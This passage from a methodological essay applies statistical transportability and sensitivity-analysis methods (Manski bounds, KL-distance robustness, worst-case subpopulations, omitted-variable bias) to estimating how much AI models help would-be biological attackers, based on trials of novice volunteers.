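A cheaper way to narrow the range is to measure how well the missing type of attacker does without AI. If trained biologists already complete a task 90% of the time, AI can add at most 10 points for them, and the top of the range falls from 22.2 to 13.2. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts without AI scored 22% on a test of virology troubleshooting, so AI could change their score by anything from −22 to 78 points. Novices gained 23 points. For an equal mix of novices and experts, the average gain would therefore be between 0.5 and 50.5 points. This range is still very wide, but half as wide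 as it would be if nobody had tested the experts.

Analysts more often leave out a missing type or substitute another type for it. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Transportability without positivity*, using a trial that texted some people an offer of a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections and others an offer of an appointment at a walk-in clinic. They removed the women from the data, then tried to predict the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit got tested, compared with 21% of those offered an appointment, a difference of 32 points.

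If we assume nothing about women and ignore differences in age, the effect at the clinic could be anywhere from about −44 to 71 points. Reporting the result for men alone gives a single number, but not an estimate for the whole clinic, which still has to decide what to offer women. Applying the men's result to everyone also gives a single number, but it assumes that the kits help women exactly as much as men. Zivich and colleagues argue that these simple methods make stronger assumptions than an explicit model of how women might respond, because both are equivalent to a model in which the difference between men and women is exactly zero. The full trial had included women, so they could check the estimates. Neither simple method accurately estimated the effect for the whole clinic, but combining the data with a well-chosen outside model did.

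Using a novice trial to estimate the danger from all attackers involves the same shortcut.

### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Researchers have long complained that such ranges are useless. Manski recounts that the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested in 1954 that survey researchers allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause. By 1977, Cochran had played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Many researchers still agree, and someone deciding whether to release a model may find "between 2 and 22 points" little better than no answer.

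Manski replies that a wide range reflects what researchers know. When an analyst reports 3.3 points instead of 2.5 to 8.3, the extra precision comes from assuming one attacker mix, and readers who would have chosen a different mix can't tell how much the estimate depends on that assumption. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) examines possible reasons for reporting single numbers anyway and finds these reasons appealing in limited contexts at most.

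Officials sometimes insist on being told whether something is safe, not how probable that is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, responds that "safe" already implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that once officials define that level, scientists can often give an unqualified conclusion. A range of uplift can also give a plain answer once officials set a threshold. If they wanted to know whether average uplift exceeds 10 points, a range of 2.5 to 8.3 would show that it does not. If their threshold were 5 points, the range would not answer the question, and neither would a single estimate of 3.3 from a mix that nobody can verify.

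The reply is convincing against anyone who prefers a single number for its own sake, but less so against critics who doubt the limits themselves. Assuming that PhDs make up between 1% and 10% of attackers is a judgement, just as a point estimate would be, and it treats 10% as entirely possible and 11% as impossible. In the extreme combinations of Righetti's intervals for intent, PhDs could make up as much as 41% of attackers. Raising the limit from 10% to 41% would raise the highest possible uplift from 8.3 to 14.1 points, so officials with a 10-point threshold could no longer rule out uplift above it.

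## How far must the attacker mix shift to change the conclusion?

Experts may struggle to set limits on an attacker mix, and the conclusion can depend on exactly where those limits lie. An analyst can instead start from a claim, such as "average uplift among attackers is below 5 points", and look for the mix closest to the assumed one that would make the claim false. Readers can then judge whether real attackers could plausibly differ that much from the assumed mix.

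Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, develops this approach for economic policy. The simplest case has two types of people, whose average uplifts are u₀ and u₁. Average uplift reaches a threshold t when the second type's share is

s* = (t − u₀) / (u₁ − u₀)

In the invented trial, untrained people gain 10 points and trained people gain 30. The claim that average uplift is below 20 points fails once (20 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 50%, of attackers have training. Since 20% of the volunteers have training, the trained share would have to be at least 30 percentage points higher among attackers to change the conclusion. If the formula gives a share below 0% or above 100%, no mix of the two types brings the average to the threshold.

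### Which mix is nearest?

With three attacker types, many different mixes can overturn the same claim. Under Righetti's assumed success rates and implied attacker mix, average uplift is 3.3 percentage points. Shifting 1% of all attackers from others to people with STEM bachelor's degrees adds 0.091 points, so shifting about 19% raises the average to 5. Shifting about 9% from others to PhDs has the same effect.

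The second shift changes fewer attackers, but it makes PhDs six times as common, while the first doesn't quite double the share of bachelors. Which of the two is smaller depends on how we measure distance. Spini uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With p(x) for a type's share in the starting mix and q(x) for its share in the new one, it is

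KL = Σ q(x) · ln[q(x) / p(x)]

The divergence is zero when the mixes are identical and grows quickly when a rare attacker type becomes common. It is infinite if the new mix contains a type that the starting mix lacks.

| Mix | PhDs | Bachelors | Others | Average uplift | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's implied mix | 1.7% | 22.7% | 75.6% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Only PhDs replace others | 10.7% | 22.7% | 66.7% | 5 | 0.112 |
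| Only bachelors replace others | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% | 5 | 0.088 |
| Nearest mix | 5.2% | 34.2% | 60.6% | 5 | 0.064 |

The nearest mix that overturns the claim adds both PhDs and bachelor's degree holders. Spini calls this mix the least favourable distribution and measures robustness by its distance, δ*, from the starting mix. The claim holds for any mix closer than δ*.

Finding it takes one equation. The analyst multiplies each type's share by an exponential weight and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

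q(x) = p(x) · exp(λ[u(x) − t]) / Σ p(x) · exp(λ[u(x) − t])

Here λ is the number that makes the new average equal t. In this example it is about 0.07, so each extra point of uplift increases a type's weight by about 7%. As a result, the share of PhDs triples, the share of bachelors grows by half and the share of others shrinks by a fifth. The distance then follows from the same sum:

δ* = −ln Σ p(x) · exp(λ[u(x) − t])

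The sum is 0.938, which gives a δ* of 0.064. (For a claim that uplift is above a threshold, the sign in front of λ becomes negative. Readers who check the formula against Spini's own example with three income groups should get 0.249, not the 0.296 printed there.)

Spini chooses the KL distance for several reasons. Comparing only average traits can miss a shift that matters. For example, if a policy helps poor people and harms rich ones, spreading incomes further apart could reverse its overall effect without changing average income. The KL distance also stays the same whether an analyst records income in dollars or as a logarithm. And it is closely related to how many people a researcher would have to sample to notice that a population had changed. By the standard approximation, a researcher would need to know the education of about 75 attackers, compared with Righetti's 13 cases, to have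 an 80% chance of telling his mix from the nearest one in the table.

### Benchmarks from the Oregon health insurance lottery

A δ* of 0.064 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Spini shows how to make one, using data from Oregon's 2008 lottery, which offered uninsured people on low incomes a place in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. He sorted participants into 64 types using six yes-or-no traits: whether they were white, female, over 50, educated beyond high school, living in an urban area, and smokers.

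Spini has to estimate the effect on each type because the true effects are unknown. His method accepts estimates from flexible machine-learning tools such as random forests, but errors in those estimates would distort δ*. He therefore adds a correction term and splits the data into parts, so that the effects used for each part come from a model fitted to the others. With enough data, this removes most of the distortion and lets him calculate a standard error for δ*. He advises paying most attention to the lower end of the confidence interval, because overestimating δ* would make a claim look more robust than it is.

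Winning the lottery lowered the chance of having out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. The smallest shift in the mix of participants that would cancel this effect has a KL distance of 0.327. The shift needed is larger for the increase in outpatient visits (0.424) and much smaller for the increase in prescriptions (0.054).

Spini then used census data to measure how much the people who would probably have qualified in each state differed from the Oregon participants. The distance was 0.127 even for Oregon, partly because not everyone eligible had entered the lottery. It was 0.184 for Texas and 1.61 for Vermont. The distance was below 0.327 for 24 states, so the reduction in expenses should hold there too if people of the same type respond alike everywhere.

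The census data did not cover smoking, the proxy for health. The KL distance over all the traits equals the distance over the five recorded traits plus an average distance for smoking, so the distances computed from the census data are minimums. If smoking added 20% to these distances, 19 states would still be close enough, but only Oregon, Washington and Colorado would be if it doubled them.

Sampling error matters just as much. The 0.327 figure has a standard error of 0.102, so its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.16. If we use that limit, as Spini's advice implies we should, the same three states remain even if smoking adds nothing.

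The least favourable mix is also hard to recognise from averages, because most of its distance from the original mix comes from how the traits combine. It lowers the share of smokers from 64% to 54% and changes no other trait by more than 6 points.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, convert the same kind of distance to a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating exp(−KL). Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift can overturn a finding. They suggest treating values above 0.6, or a KL distance below about 0.51, as a sign of instability. Every outcome in the Oregon study would count as unstable by that standard, including the one that appears to hold in 24 states. But they also say that a threshold should depend on the shifts people expect, so comparisons with actual populations are a better guide than a fixed cut-off.

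The best available comparisons for attackers are the disagreements described earlier. If people without a STEM background never tried, which is close to the view of one of Righetti's reviewers, the mix would shift by 1.41 and average uplift would rise to 10.7 points. If they tried as often as PhDs, the mix would shift by 0.23 in the other direction and the average would fall to 1 point. If about half of attackers had STEM degrees, as in Righetti's 13 historical cases, and the ratio of PhDs to bachelors stayed the same, the mix would shift by 0.15 and the average would be 5.8 points. The claim that average uplift is below 5 points is fragile, because all three shifts are well above 0.064 and two of them break it.

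### The most affected fraction

Jeong and Namkoong's worst-case subpopulation effect is the highest average uplift in any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the study's participants.

The analyst can find the worst case without checking every possible group. They rank people by the uplift expected for their type and take the top fraction α, because no other group of that size or larger can have a higher average. The worst-case effect is therefore a tail average, the mean expected uplift of everyone above a cut-off. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value-at-risk, to find their average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

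Jeong and Namkoong illustrate it with effects that follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, where a negative effect is the desired one. The average over the worst-affected fraction is

mean + standard deviation × φ(z) / α

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. For the worst-affected 90%, z is −1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average is −0.1 + 0.1755/0.9, or about 0.095. The paper prints 0.184, which does not follow from its formula. Its point survives the correction, because the average effect still changes sign when the analyst leaves out the 10% of people who benefit most. Leaving out 5% would be enough.

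By the same method, the most affected 58% of attackers in Righetti's mix gain 5 points on average. That group contains everyone with a PhD or a bachelor's degree and a little under half of the others. So average uplift stays below 5 points as long as no type is more than about 1.7 times (1/0.58) as common among real attackers as in Righetti's mix.

Jeong and Namkoong offer several ways to choose α. An analyst can base it on a judgment of how biased the recruitment was, or on the size of the smallest group to which the finding should apply. An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one value can calculate the effect for many values and report the α at which the effect crosses the threshold, as with the 58% above.

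Records of past attackers can also suggest a value for α. Among past attackers whose education is known, postgraduate education was about eight times as common as it was among the volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues. To allow for a shift that large, α can be no more than about one eighth.

A study of Medicaid shows what this kind of warning can catch. Using a 2009 survey, Jeong and Namkoong estimated that enrolment made people more likely to visit a doctor. The average effect was statistically significant, but the worst-case effect was not, even for groups as large as 80% of the sample. The average effect also lost its significance over the following decade, as groups that had benefited more became a smaller part of the population. (Medicaid enrolment was not random in this survey, so the estimates also depend on adjusting for every important difference between people who enrolled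 and people who did not.)

### What each measure needs and reports

| | Spini | Jeong and Namkoong |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst chooses | A threshold | A fraction, or a threshold to solve for it |
| The method reports | The distance to the nearest mix that breaks the claim, and the mix itself | The worst average effect over groups of that size |
| Limit on the shift | Total KL distance | No type more than 1/α times as common |
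| Claim that uplift is below 5 points fails at | 0.064 | 58% |

Both methods need a starting mix and an estimate of uplift for each attacker type, but neither needs data on attackers. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) studies the same smallest KL shift. It argues that people find it easier to decide how bad a result they would tolerate than how large a shift to expect. That seems right for uplift too, since officials have more basis for choosing a threshold in percentage points than a distance between mixes of unknown attackers.

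The fraction is easier to interpret, though, once an analyst has the answer. Few experts could say whether a KL distance of 0.064 is plausible, but many could discuss whether PhDs might be twice as common as Righetti assumed. Spini's method also produces the least favourable mix, which experts can judge in the same way. In this example, that mix is well within the previous section's illustrative limits for PhDs and people with bachelor's degrees.

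### Why a narrow trial can look robust

Both methods only reweight people like the ones in the study, so if every volunteer is a novice, neither can show how trained attackers would respond. Any mix containing a trained biologist is then at an infinite KL distance from the study's mix, and no subgroup of the volunteers includes one.

Leaving people out of a trial can make its finding look more robust. Suppose the invented trial had recruited only untrained volunteers, who all gain 10 points. No reweighting could push average uplift above 20 points, so the claim that it is below 20 would appear to hold for any mix of attackers. In the original trial, which had both types, a shift with a KL distance of 0.22 is enough to overturn that claim. If 70% of attackers have training, the true average is 24, so the trial without trained volunteers would give more confidence in a false claim.

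*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) describes this trade-off in general terms. Effects vary across the target population by a fixed amount, so the less of that variation a study's sample captures, the more of it lies among people the study missed. The estimate becomes more stable for the kinds of people who took part, but the bias from leaving out the others can grow.

An analyst can still calculate a break-even share for a missing type by assuming a value for its uplift. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues gained 13.6 points on the cell culture task. If trained attackers gained U points, Spini's two-type formula shows that average uplift would reach 20 points when their share was

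(20 − 13.6) / (U − 13.6)

If trained attackers gained 30 points, they would have to make up 39% of all attackers to change the conclusion. If they gained 50 points, 18% would be enough, and if they gained less than 20, no share would be large enough. Presenting a range of such pairs makes clear that the trial measured uplift for only one of the two groups.

Reweighting also doesn't account for differences in setting. Boyarsky and colleagues point out that even when the people in two places are alike, the effect can depend on features of the place that the original data don't capture. Unlike a break-even mix, a limit on how far outcomes may shift between volunteers and attackers, such as the one Asiaee and colleagues propose, addresses this problem.

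### When type-specific uplift is poorly estimated

Small trials distort both measures because noise makes types look more different than they are. Suppose AI gave every volunteer in the trial by Hong and colleagues the same 13.6 points of uplift on cell culture. If the researchers split the volunteers into halves and estimated the uplift for each, the two estimates would differ by about 12 points on average through chance alone. The half with the higher estimate would appear to gain about 20 points. In about 40% of such trials, some mix of the two halves would appear to reach 20 points, although the true uplift for any mix would be 13.6 points.

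The difference between the halves is not statistically significant, but treating it as zero is also a mistake, because it makes every claim about average uplift appear to hold for any mix of attackers. A trial of this size would usually miss a true gap of 20 points. If the gap were that large, the two halves would gain 3.6 and 23.6 points, and average uplift would reach 20 points if 82% of attackers resembled the half that benefited more.

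Jeong and Namkoong correct for errors in estimated effects much as Spini does, but the corrections rely on large samples. In their experiment on attitudes to welfare, estimates of the worst-case effect were stable with between 5,000 and about 20,000 survey responses. For a fraction of one eighth, an analyst of the cell culture results would average over about 19 volunteers, split between the two groups. The standard error would be about 22 points, even if the analyst knew which 19 benefited most. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the smallest KL shift also becomes harder to estimate as the threshold moves towards extreme outcomes, and that no statistical method can avoid this.

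The uplift figures in the three-type example are assumed, and the break-even mix is very sensitive to them. If bachelors gain 10 points from AI, the 5-point claim becomes false when 19 points of share move from others to bachelors. If they gain 15, a shift of 4 points is enough, and if they gain 5, it takes a shift of 69. If they gain 18, the claim is already false under Righetti's mix.

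## How much error could one unmeasured trait cause?

Attackers may also differ from volunteers of the same education in unmeasured traits, which break-even mixes don't cover. At least four such traits might matter, and each could make the true uplift higher or lower than the trial's figure.

Persistence is one such trait. AI might help persistent people more, because people who give up early may never reach the stage where good advice is useful. But AI also saves time, which could matter more to less persistent people. In the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, half of the people with AI had succeeded at cell culture after about 31 days, while the group without AI took about 45 days to reach that share. Someone willing to work for only five weeks might need AI to succeed, while a more patient person would succeed without it.

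Attackers are presumably more willing to break rules than volunteers. The trial blocked email and messaging, forbade volunteers to study the tasks between sessions, and excluded anyone who refused to follow its rules. A rule-breaker could spend every evening questioning an AI model, which would raise uplift. But they could also ask strangers online for help, which would improve their chances without AI and leave less for AI to add.

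The volunteers worked alone, while most people in START's database belonged to a cell or group. A knowledgeable colleague could lower uplift by answering questions that a novice would otherwise ask an AI model, or raise it by catching the model's mistakes.

Attackers may also be better or worse than the volunteers at using AI tools. Every volunteer had four hours of training, but some of those with access barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. A skilled user might benefit far more. However, the heaviest users did not do significantly better at cell culture, and people with more prior experience of AI seemed, if anything, to gain less.

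### The bias formula

Take people with the same education and divide them into those who have the trait and those who don't. Let q be the share of volunteers with the trait and p the share of attackers with it. Let u₁ be the uplift for people who have it and u₀ the uplift for people who don't. The trial measures u₀ + q(u₁ − u₀). If the trait is the only relevant difference between the groups, uplift among attackers is u₀ + p(u₁ − u₀). Subtracting the trial's figure from this gives

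error = (u₁ − u₀) × (p − q)

The error is how much more uplift people with the trait get than people without it, multiplied by how much more common the trait is among attackers than among volunteers. If the result is negative, the trial overstates uplift among attackers. In the invented trial, persistent people gained 40 points more than others and were 25 points rarer among trained attackers than among volunteers, so the error is 40 × (−0.25), or −10 points.

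In the real trial, AI raised success at cell culture by 13.6 points. If a trait is 50 points rarer among attackers than among volunteers, it would have to add 13.6/0.5, or about 27 points of uplift, for the average uplift among attackers to be zero. The table also shows how much uplift a trait more common among attackers would have to add to raise their average to 20 points.

| Gap between attackers and volunteers | Added uplift that would erase the gain, if attackers have the trait less often | Added uplift that would raise the average to 20 points, if attackers have it more often |
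|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 136 | 64 |
| 25 points | 54 | 26 |
| 50 points | 27 | 13 |
| 75 points | 18 | 9 |

If the gap is only 10 points, no plausible trait erases the gain, because AI would have to greatly improve some people's chances and greatly reduce other people's.

Even if the trait's frequency differs more between volunteers and attackers, average uplift among attackers usually can't fall to zero unless AI makes some people less likely to succeed. Suppose 80% of volunteers and 30% of attackers have the trait. For average uplift among attackers to be zero, people with the trait must gain about 19 points from AI and people without it must lose about 8. If we assume that AI doesn't lower the average success rate of people with or without the trait, uplift among attackers must be at least 13.6 × p/q, which here is 13.6 × 0.3/0.8 = 5.1 points.

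### Persistence as a worked case

The volunteers attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, and 128 of the 153 (84%) met the trial's standard for full attendance, which was normally at least 35 sessions. An hourly wage and a bonus for finishing gave them good reason to attend.

Righetti estimates that only about 32% of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue to three months, with a 90% interval of 20% to 60%. He based this estimate partly on past bomb plots and biological cases, in which 46% to 58% of plotters lasted three months. He also drew on the forecasting survey, where the typical answer was about 35%. He assumes that attackers of every education level are equally persistent, and suggests that many might give up because they know of easier ways to attack.

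If 84% and 32% measure the same trait, the gap is 52 points, so persistence would have to add about 26 points of uplift to erase the cell culture gain. At the ends of Righetti's interval, the required uplift would be 21 or 57 points.

But these two percentages measure different things. The trial lasted eight weeks, not three months. In Righetti's model, about half of attackers drop out each time the duration doubles, so a little over half would still be working after eight weeks. That shrinks the gap to about 30 points and raises the required difference in uplift to about 45. The trial's 39 half-days also total only 156 hours, roughly one month of full-time work. If Righetti's month of effort means full-time work, every attacker he counts would last as long as the trial, and attackers would be the more persistent group. No one knows how many volunteers would have kept coming without pay.

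The formula also depends on how much persistence changes uplift. In the survey behind Righetti's model, the median respondent gave people with STEM bachelor's degrees a 0.8% chance of laboratory success without AI after three months and 7% after twelve, which suggests that persistence matters a great deal for unaided success. But a trait can predict success without changing uplift, as reasoning ability seemed to do in the trial. Righetti argues that AI would add many successes only if it helped people who would otherwise stop after three to six months, because few attackers last longer.

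It is tempting to look for the answer in the trial's attendance records.

| | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 |
| Full attenders | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 |
| Everyone else | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | −1.3 |

At face value, AI helped persistent people by 17.2 points and did essentially nothing for the rest (−1.3 points). If 32% of attackers are persistent, average uplift would be 0.32 × 17.2 + 0.68 × (−1.3), or 4.6 points, about a third of the trial's figure.

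This comparison isn't causal, because volunteers decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in. Imagine 100 volunteers in each group. Half always succeed, and the other half, the strugglers, succeed one time in five if they stay. Without AI, 20 of the strugglers leave. With AI, 40 leave, perhaps because wrong answers discourage them. Among those who stay, 56 of 80 succeed without AI (70%) and 52 of 60 succeed with it (87%). AI appears to raise the success rate of full attenders by 17 percentage points, although it reduced total successes from 56 to 52.

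In the actual trial, 64 people in each group attended fully, which is mildly reassuring, but the two sets of 64 may have been different kinds of people. Finishing all five tasks early also counted as full attendance, so people could be counted as attending fully because they succeeded. Two of the people assigned to AI left within 48 hours without using it, so we can't tell from their failures how much it would have helped them. The last row of the table covers only 25 people, and its 95% interval runs from about −32 to 28 points.

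A sound comparison would measure persistence before assigning people to groups. Hong and colleagues gave volunteers questionnaires on perfectionism and on confidence in their abilities, either of which might be related to persistence. But they collected the baseline surveys at the fifth session, when volunteers already knew their group. Their published tests for effect modifiers also do not include either questionnaire.

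AI might also make people more persistent, which Righetti mentions but leaves out of his model. Suppose attackers who stop early always fail, while those who continue succeed as often as the trial volunteers who attended fully. If 32% continue whether or not they have AI, uplift is 5.5 points. If AI raises that share to 48%, uplift is 18.3 points. Pay kept most volunteers in both groups coming, so the trial was unlikely to detect this effect.

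### When the trial recorded the trait

The problem is easier if researchers measured a trait in the trial but don't know how common it is among attackers. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) use the trial to estimate how the effect changes with the trait. The analyst then has to supply only the trait's average among attackers, and can try a range of values.

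One example uses data built to resemble an HIV trial in which 46% of patients had severe immune suppression. Nobody knew the share in the target population. But across possible shares from 20% to 60%, the estimated benefit changed only from about 36 to 39 immune cells per unit of blood, so the missing information hardly mattered.

The same method gives a much wider range for prior AI use in the cell culture task. AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 overall, but each additional standard deviation of prior AI use multiplied the estimated odds ratio by 0.57. If attackers average one standard deviation more experience than the volunteers, their odds ratio is about 1.0, meaning no benefit. If they average one standard deviation less, it is about 3.1. The factor of 0.57 is very uncertain, so the odds ratio for the more experienced attackers could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1.

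That pattern was not statistically significant, but Nguyen and colleagues advise against dropping such a pattern when the estimated change is not negligible, since trials usually lack the power to detect effect modifiers. They also warn, correcting an earlier paper of their own, that their method does not work for a trait the trial never recorded. An analyst would need to know how common that trait was in the sample after reweighting, and nobody has a basis for judging that.

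### When nobody recorded it

*Causal effect on a target population* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) derives the same product of strength and gap for a trait missing from both sets of data. The errors from several missing traits add up, so they can cancel if, for example, attackers are less persistent but better at using AI.

If the hidden trait is related to measured ones, adjusting for those reduces the error it causes. Suppose persistence is 50 percentage points rarer among attackers than among volunteers. Suppose also that educated people tend to be more persistent, and that reweighting the volunteers to match attackers' education closes 20 points of the gap. If persistence adds 27 points of uplift, the remaining 30-point gap causes an error of about 8 points, instead of 13.6 without reweighting.

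Colnet and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, filling in a missing trait with linear predictions, such as persistence predicted from education, leaves exactly the same error as ignoring the trait, because the predictions add no new information. An imperfect measure of the trait does reduce the error. If half of the variation in a persistence questionnaire is noise, using it removes half of the error.

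They assume a continuous outcome and an effect that changes linearly with the trait. Success at a laboratory task is a yes-or-no outcome, but the simple formula for a yes-or-no trait still holds because it only averages over two groups. Their assumption that traits are related in the same way in both populations is a more serious problem. For example, education may be correlated with patience among students in Boston but not among people who have chosen to commit an attack.

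Analysts may also find it hard to say whether a trait could plausibly add 27 points of uplift. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, instead uses parameters that can't exceed known limits. She starts from the ideal weights, meaning those an analyst would give the volunteers if the hidden trait were visible. The size of the error depends on how far the actual weights, w, fall short of them:

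error = ρ × √[var(w) × R²/(1 − R²) × σ²]

R² is the share of variation in the ideal weights that the actual weights miss, and lies between 0 and 1. ρ is the correlation between the errors in the weights and each person's uplift, and lies between −1 and 1. σ² is the variance of uplift across individuals. No trial can measure σ² directly, because nobody attempts the task both with and without AI under identical conditions, but the success rates in the two groups set limits on it.

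Huang uses the example of an American job-training programme, where the unmeasured trait is motivation. Reweighting the women at the Omaha site to resemble those at 15 other sites raised the estimated gain in earnings from about $1,110 to $1,360. If education and previous earnings already capture most differences in motivation, both R² and the remaining error are small.

In the invented uplift trial, the weights of 0.375 and 3.5 have a variance of 1.56, and the success rates of 14% and 28% mean that σ² is at most 0.40. If σ² is 0.40, a hidden trait could erase the transported estimate of 24 points by explaining 26% of the variation in each of two things, the ideal weights and individual uplift. Huang calls this percentage the robustness value. It would be 42% if σ² were 0.12, its lowest possible value, which occurs when everyone who succeeds without AI would also succeed with it.

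### The partial R-squared version

A partial R² is the share of the remaining variation that a trait explains after accounting for the measured traits. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) uses one partial R² for each half of the bias formula. The first is the share of the variation in uplift that the hidden trait explains. The second is the share of the variation in group membership that the trait explains in a hypothetical list with equal numbers of volunteers and attackers.

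To cause an error of size B, the product of the two shares must be at least

V × (1 − R²ₘ) × (B/σ)²

V is the variance of group membership, which is 0.25 for a list with equal numbers from each group. R²ₘ is the share of that variance that the measured traits explain, and σ is the standard deviation of individual uplift that remains after accounting for those traits.

For the cell culture result with no adjustment for measured traits, R²ₘ is zero. If people who succeed without AI are at least as likely as others to succeed with it, σ is at most 68 points. The product then only has to reach 0.25 × (13.6/68)² = 0.01 to erase the gain. A trait that explained 10% of the variation in uplift and 10% of the difference between volunteers and attackers would be enough.

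If 84% of volunteers and 32% of attackers were persistent, persistence would explain about 28% of the variation in group membership, so it would need to explain only about 4% of the variation in uplift. This is the same 26-point difference as before, in different units. An analyst should report both figures, because 4% sounds easy to reach and 26 points sounds demanding. Colnet and colleagues prefer the original units because an R² has no sign, so it can't show whether the trial overstates or understates the effect.

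The method doesn't show which values are right. Asiaee and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. In the simplest one, the range for possible bias missed the true effect whenever they assumed the hidden trait was weaker than it was. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* argues more generally that earlier methods work only for continuous outcomes, need trial data on the trait, or use too many parameters or ones that are too hard to interpret.

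### Measured traits as benchmarks

Benchmarking compares the hidden trait with one that researchers did measure. The analyst treats a measured trait, such as age, as if it were missing and calculates how strongly it is related to the effect and to trial membership. In an example from Asiaee and colleagues, the product of these two strengths is 0.02 for age, the strongest measured trait, and would have to be 0.04 for a hidden trait to reverse the finding. A subject expert may be able to judge whether a hidden trait could be twice as strong as age by this measure.

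*Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) applies Huang's version to ECHO, an American research programme on child health. An unmeasured trait would have to explain 47% of the variation in both the weights and the effect to reduce the estimated effect to zero. But a trait 2.35 times as strong as the mother's education would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

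For uplift trials, published data provide at most half of each benchmark. Taken at face value, prior AI use changed the cell culture uplift by about 13 points per standard deviation. That explains roughly 4% of the variation in individual uplift, while biology experience explains less than 2%. A hidden trait as strong as prior AI use, combined with the 52-point gap in persistence, would be just about enough to erase the gain. But an analyst can't calculate the other half of either benchmark, because nobody has measured prior AI use or biology experience among attackers.

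If 36% of attackers and 5% of volunteers have postgraduate education, education explains about 15% of the difference between the groups. But the trial had too few postgraduates to measure how education changes uplift.

Even with better data, benchmarks would not be conclusive. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022), which develops similar tools for surveys, warns that a comparison may look reassuring only because the measured traits explain very little. A hidden trait might have to be ten times as strong as biology experience to change a conclusion, but that isn't reassuring if biology experience hardly matters. For this reason, the paper proposes no cut-off for a safe result.

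### When the hidden trait is malicious intent

Benchmarking against measured traits does not work for malicious intent. Every attacker has it and presumably almost no volunteer does, so it explains nearly all of the difference between the two groups. No measured trait explains nearly as much, so an expert has no basis for judging whether intent is "twice as strong as age".

The analyst can't use the trial to estimate how intent changes uplift either, because it included no malicious people. The bias formula still holds, but it becomes circular. With a gap of 100 points, the error equals the difference in uplift between malicious people and volunteers, which is what the analyst was trying to estimate.

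One reply is that intent may have little direct effect. Wanting to cause harm doesn't obviously make anyone better or worse at following a model's advice. Intent may matter mainly because of what comes with it, for example working in secret, having nobody to ask and fearing arrest. Researchers can impose some of these conditions on ordinary volunteers, as Hong and colleagues did when they cut off outside help. A future trial could also randomly vary pay or deadlines to see whether uplift changes. Fear of prison and devotion to a cause are much harder to reproduce in a trial. To account for them, an analyst has to set a limit on the total difference between attackers and volunteers without specifying which trait causes it.

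## What can be said when the unmeasured differences cannot be named?

An analyst who can't name the trait that separates attackers from volunteers can still assume a limit on how much it changes outcomes. The outcome-shift model of Asiaee and colleagues compares attackers with volunteers of the same type and sets a limit, Λ, on how much more or less likely any outcome can be among the attackers. If Λ is 2, every outcome must be at least half as likely and at most twice as likely among attackers as among those volunteers. The limit applies separately to people with AI and people without it.

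When Λ is 1, attackers respond exactly as volunteers do, and the result is the ordinary transported estimate. As Λ grows, the identified set widens. Λ covers all unmeasured differences at once, whether they come from one strong trait, many weak ones, a different version of the AI model or the strain of working in secret. This makes it suitable for modeling the effect of malicious intent.

Λ is also stricter than a limit on the KL distance. The KL distance averages over all outcomes, so a large change in a rare outcome barely affects it. If volunteers succeed 0.1% of the time and attackers 1%, the KL distance is only 0.014, but Λ has to be 10.

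### Finding the worst case by sorting

Suppose five volunteers with AI write plans that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, an average of 5.6. If Λ is 2, finding the highest average that attackers could have takes four steps.

1. Sort the scores and give each volunteer an equal share, here 20%.
2. Divide every share by Λ. Each volunteer now has 10%, which leaves 50% to hand out.
3. Starting from the highest score, raise each share to at most Λ times its original size, until nothing is left. The 10 goes up to 40%, and the 7 gets the remaining 20 points and ends at 30%.
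4. Average the scores using the new shares: 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 2) = 7.2.

Starting from the lowest score instead gives the lowest possible average, 4.2.

Asiaee and colleagues prove that no other arrangement gives a higher average. If a higher score has less than its maximum share and a lower score has more than its minimum, moving some share from the lower to the higher raises the average. In the best arrangement, therefore, every outcome above some threshold is Λ times as likely as before and every outcome below it is 1/Λ times as likely, with at most one outcome changed by a factor between the two. The outcomes above the threshold belong to the top 1/(Λ + 1) of volunteers, or a third of them when Λ is 2.

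If the analyst has reweighted the volunteers to match an attacker mix, those weights replace the equal shares in the first step. But the published algorithm then sorts everyone in a group together, although the model's definition applies the limit within each type. This lets the attacker mix change as well, which can make the range too wide. In the invented trial, with 70% of attackers trained and Λ at 2, sorting everyone together gives a highest possible uplift of 62 points, while applying the limit to trained and untrained people separately gives 56.

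### When the outcome is success or failure

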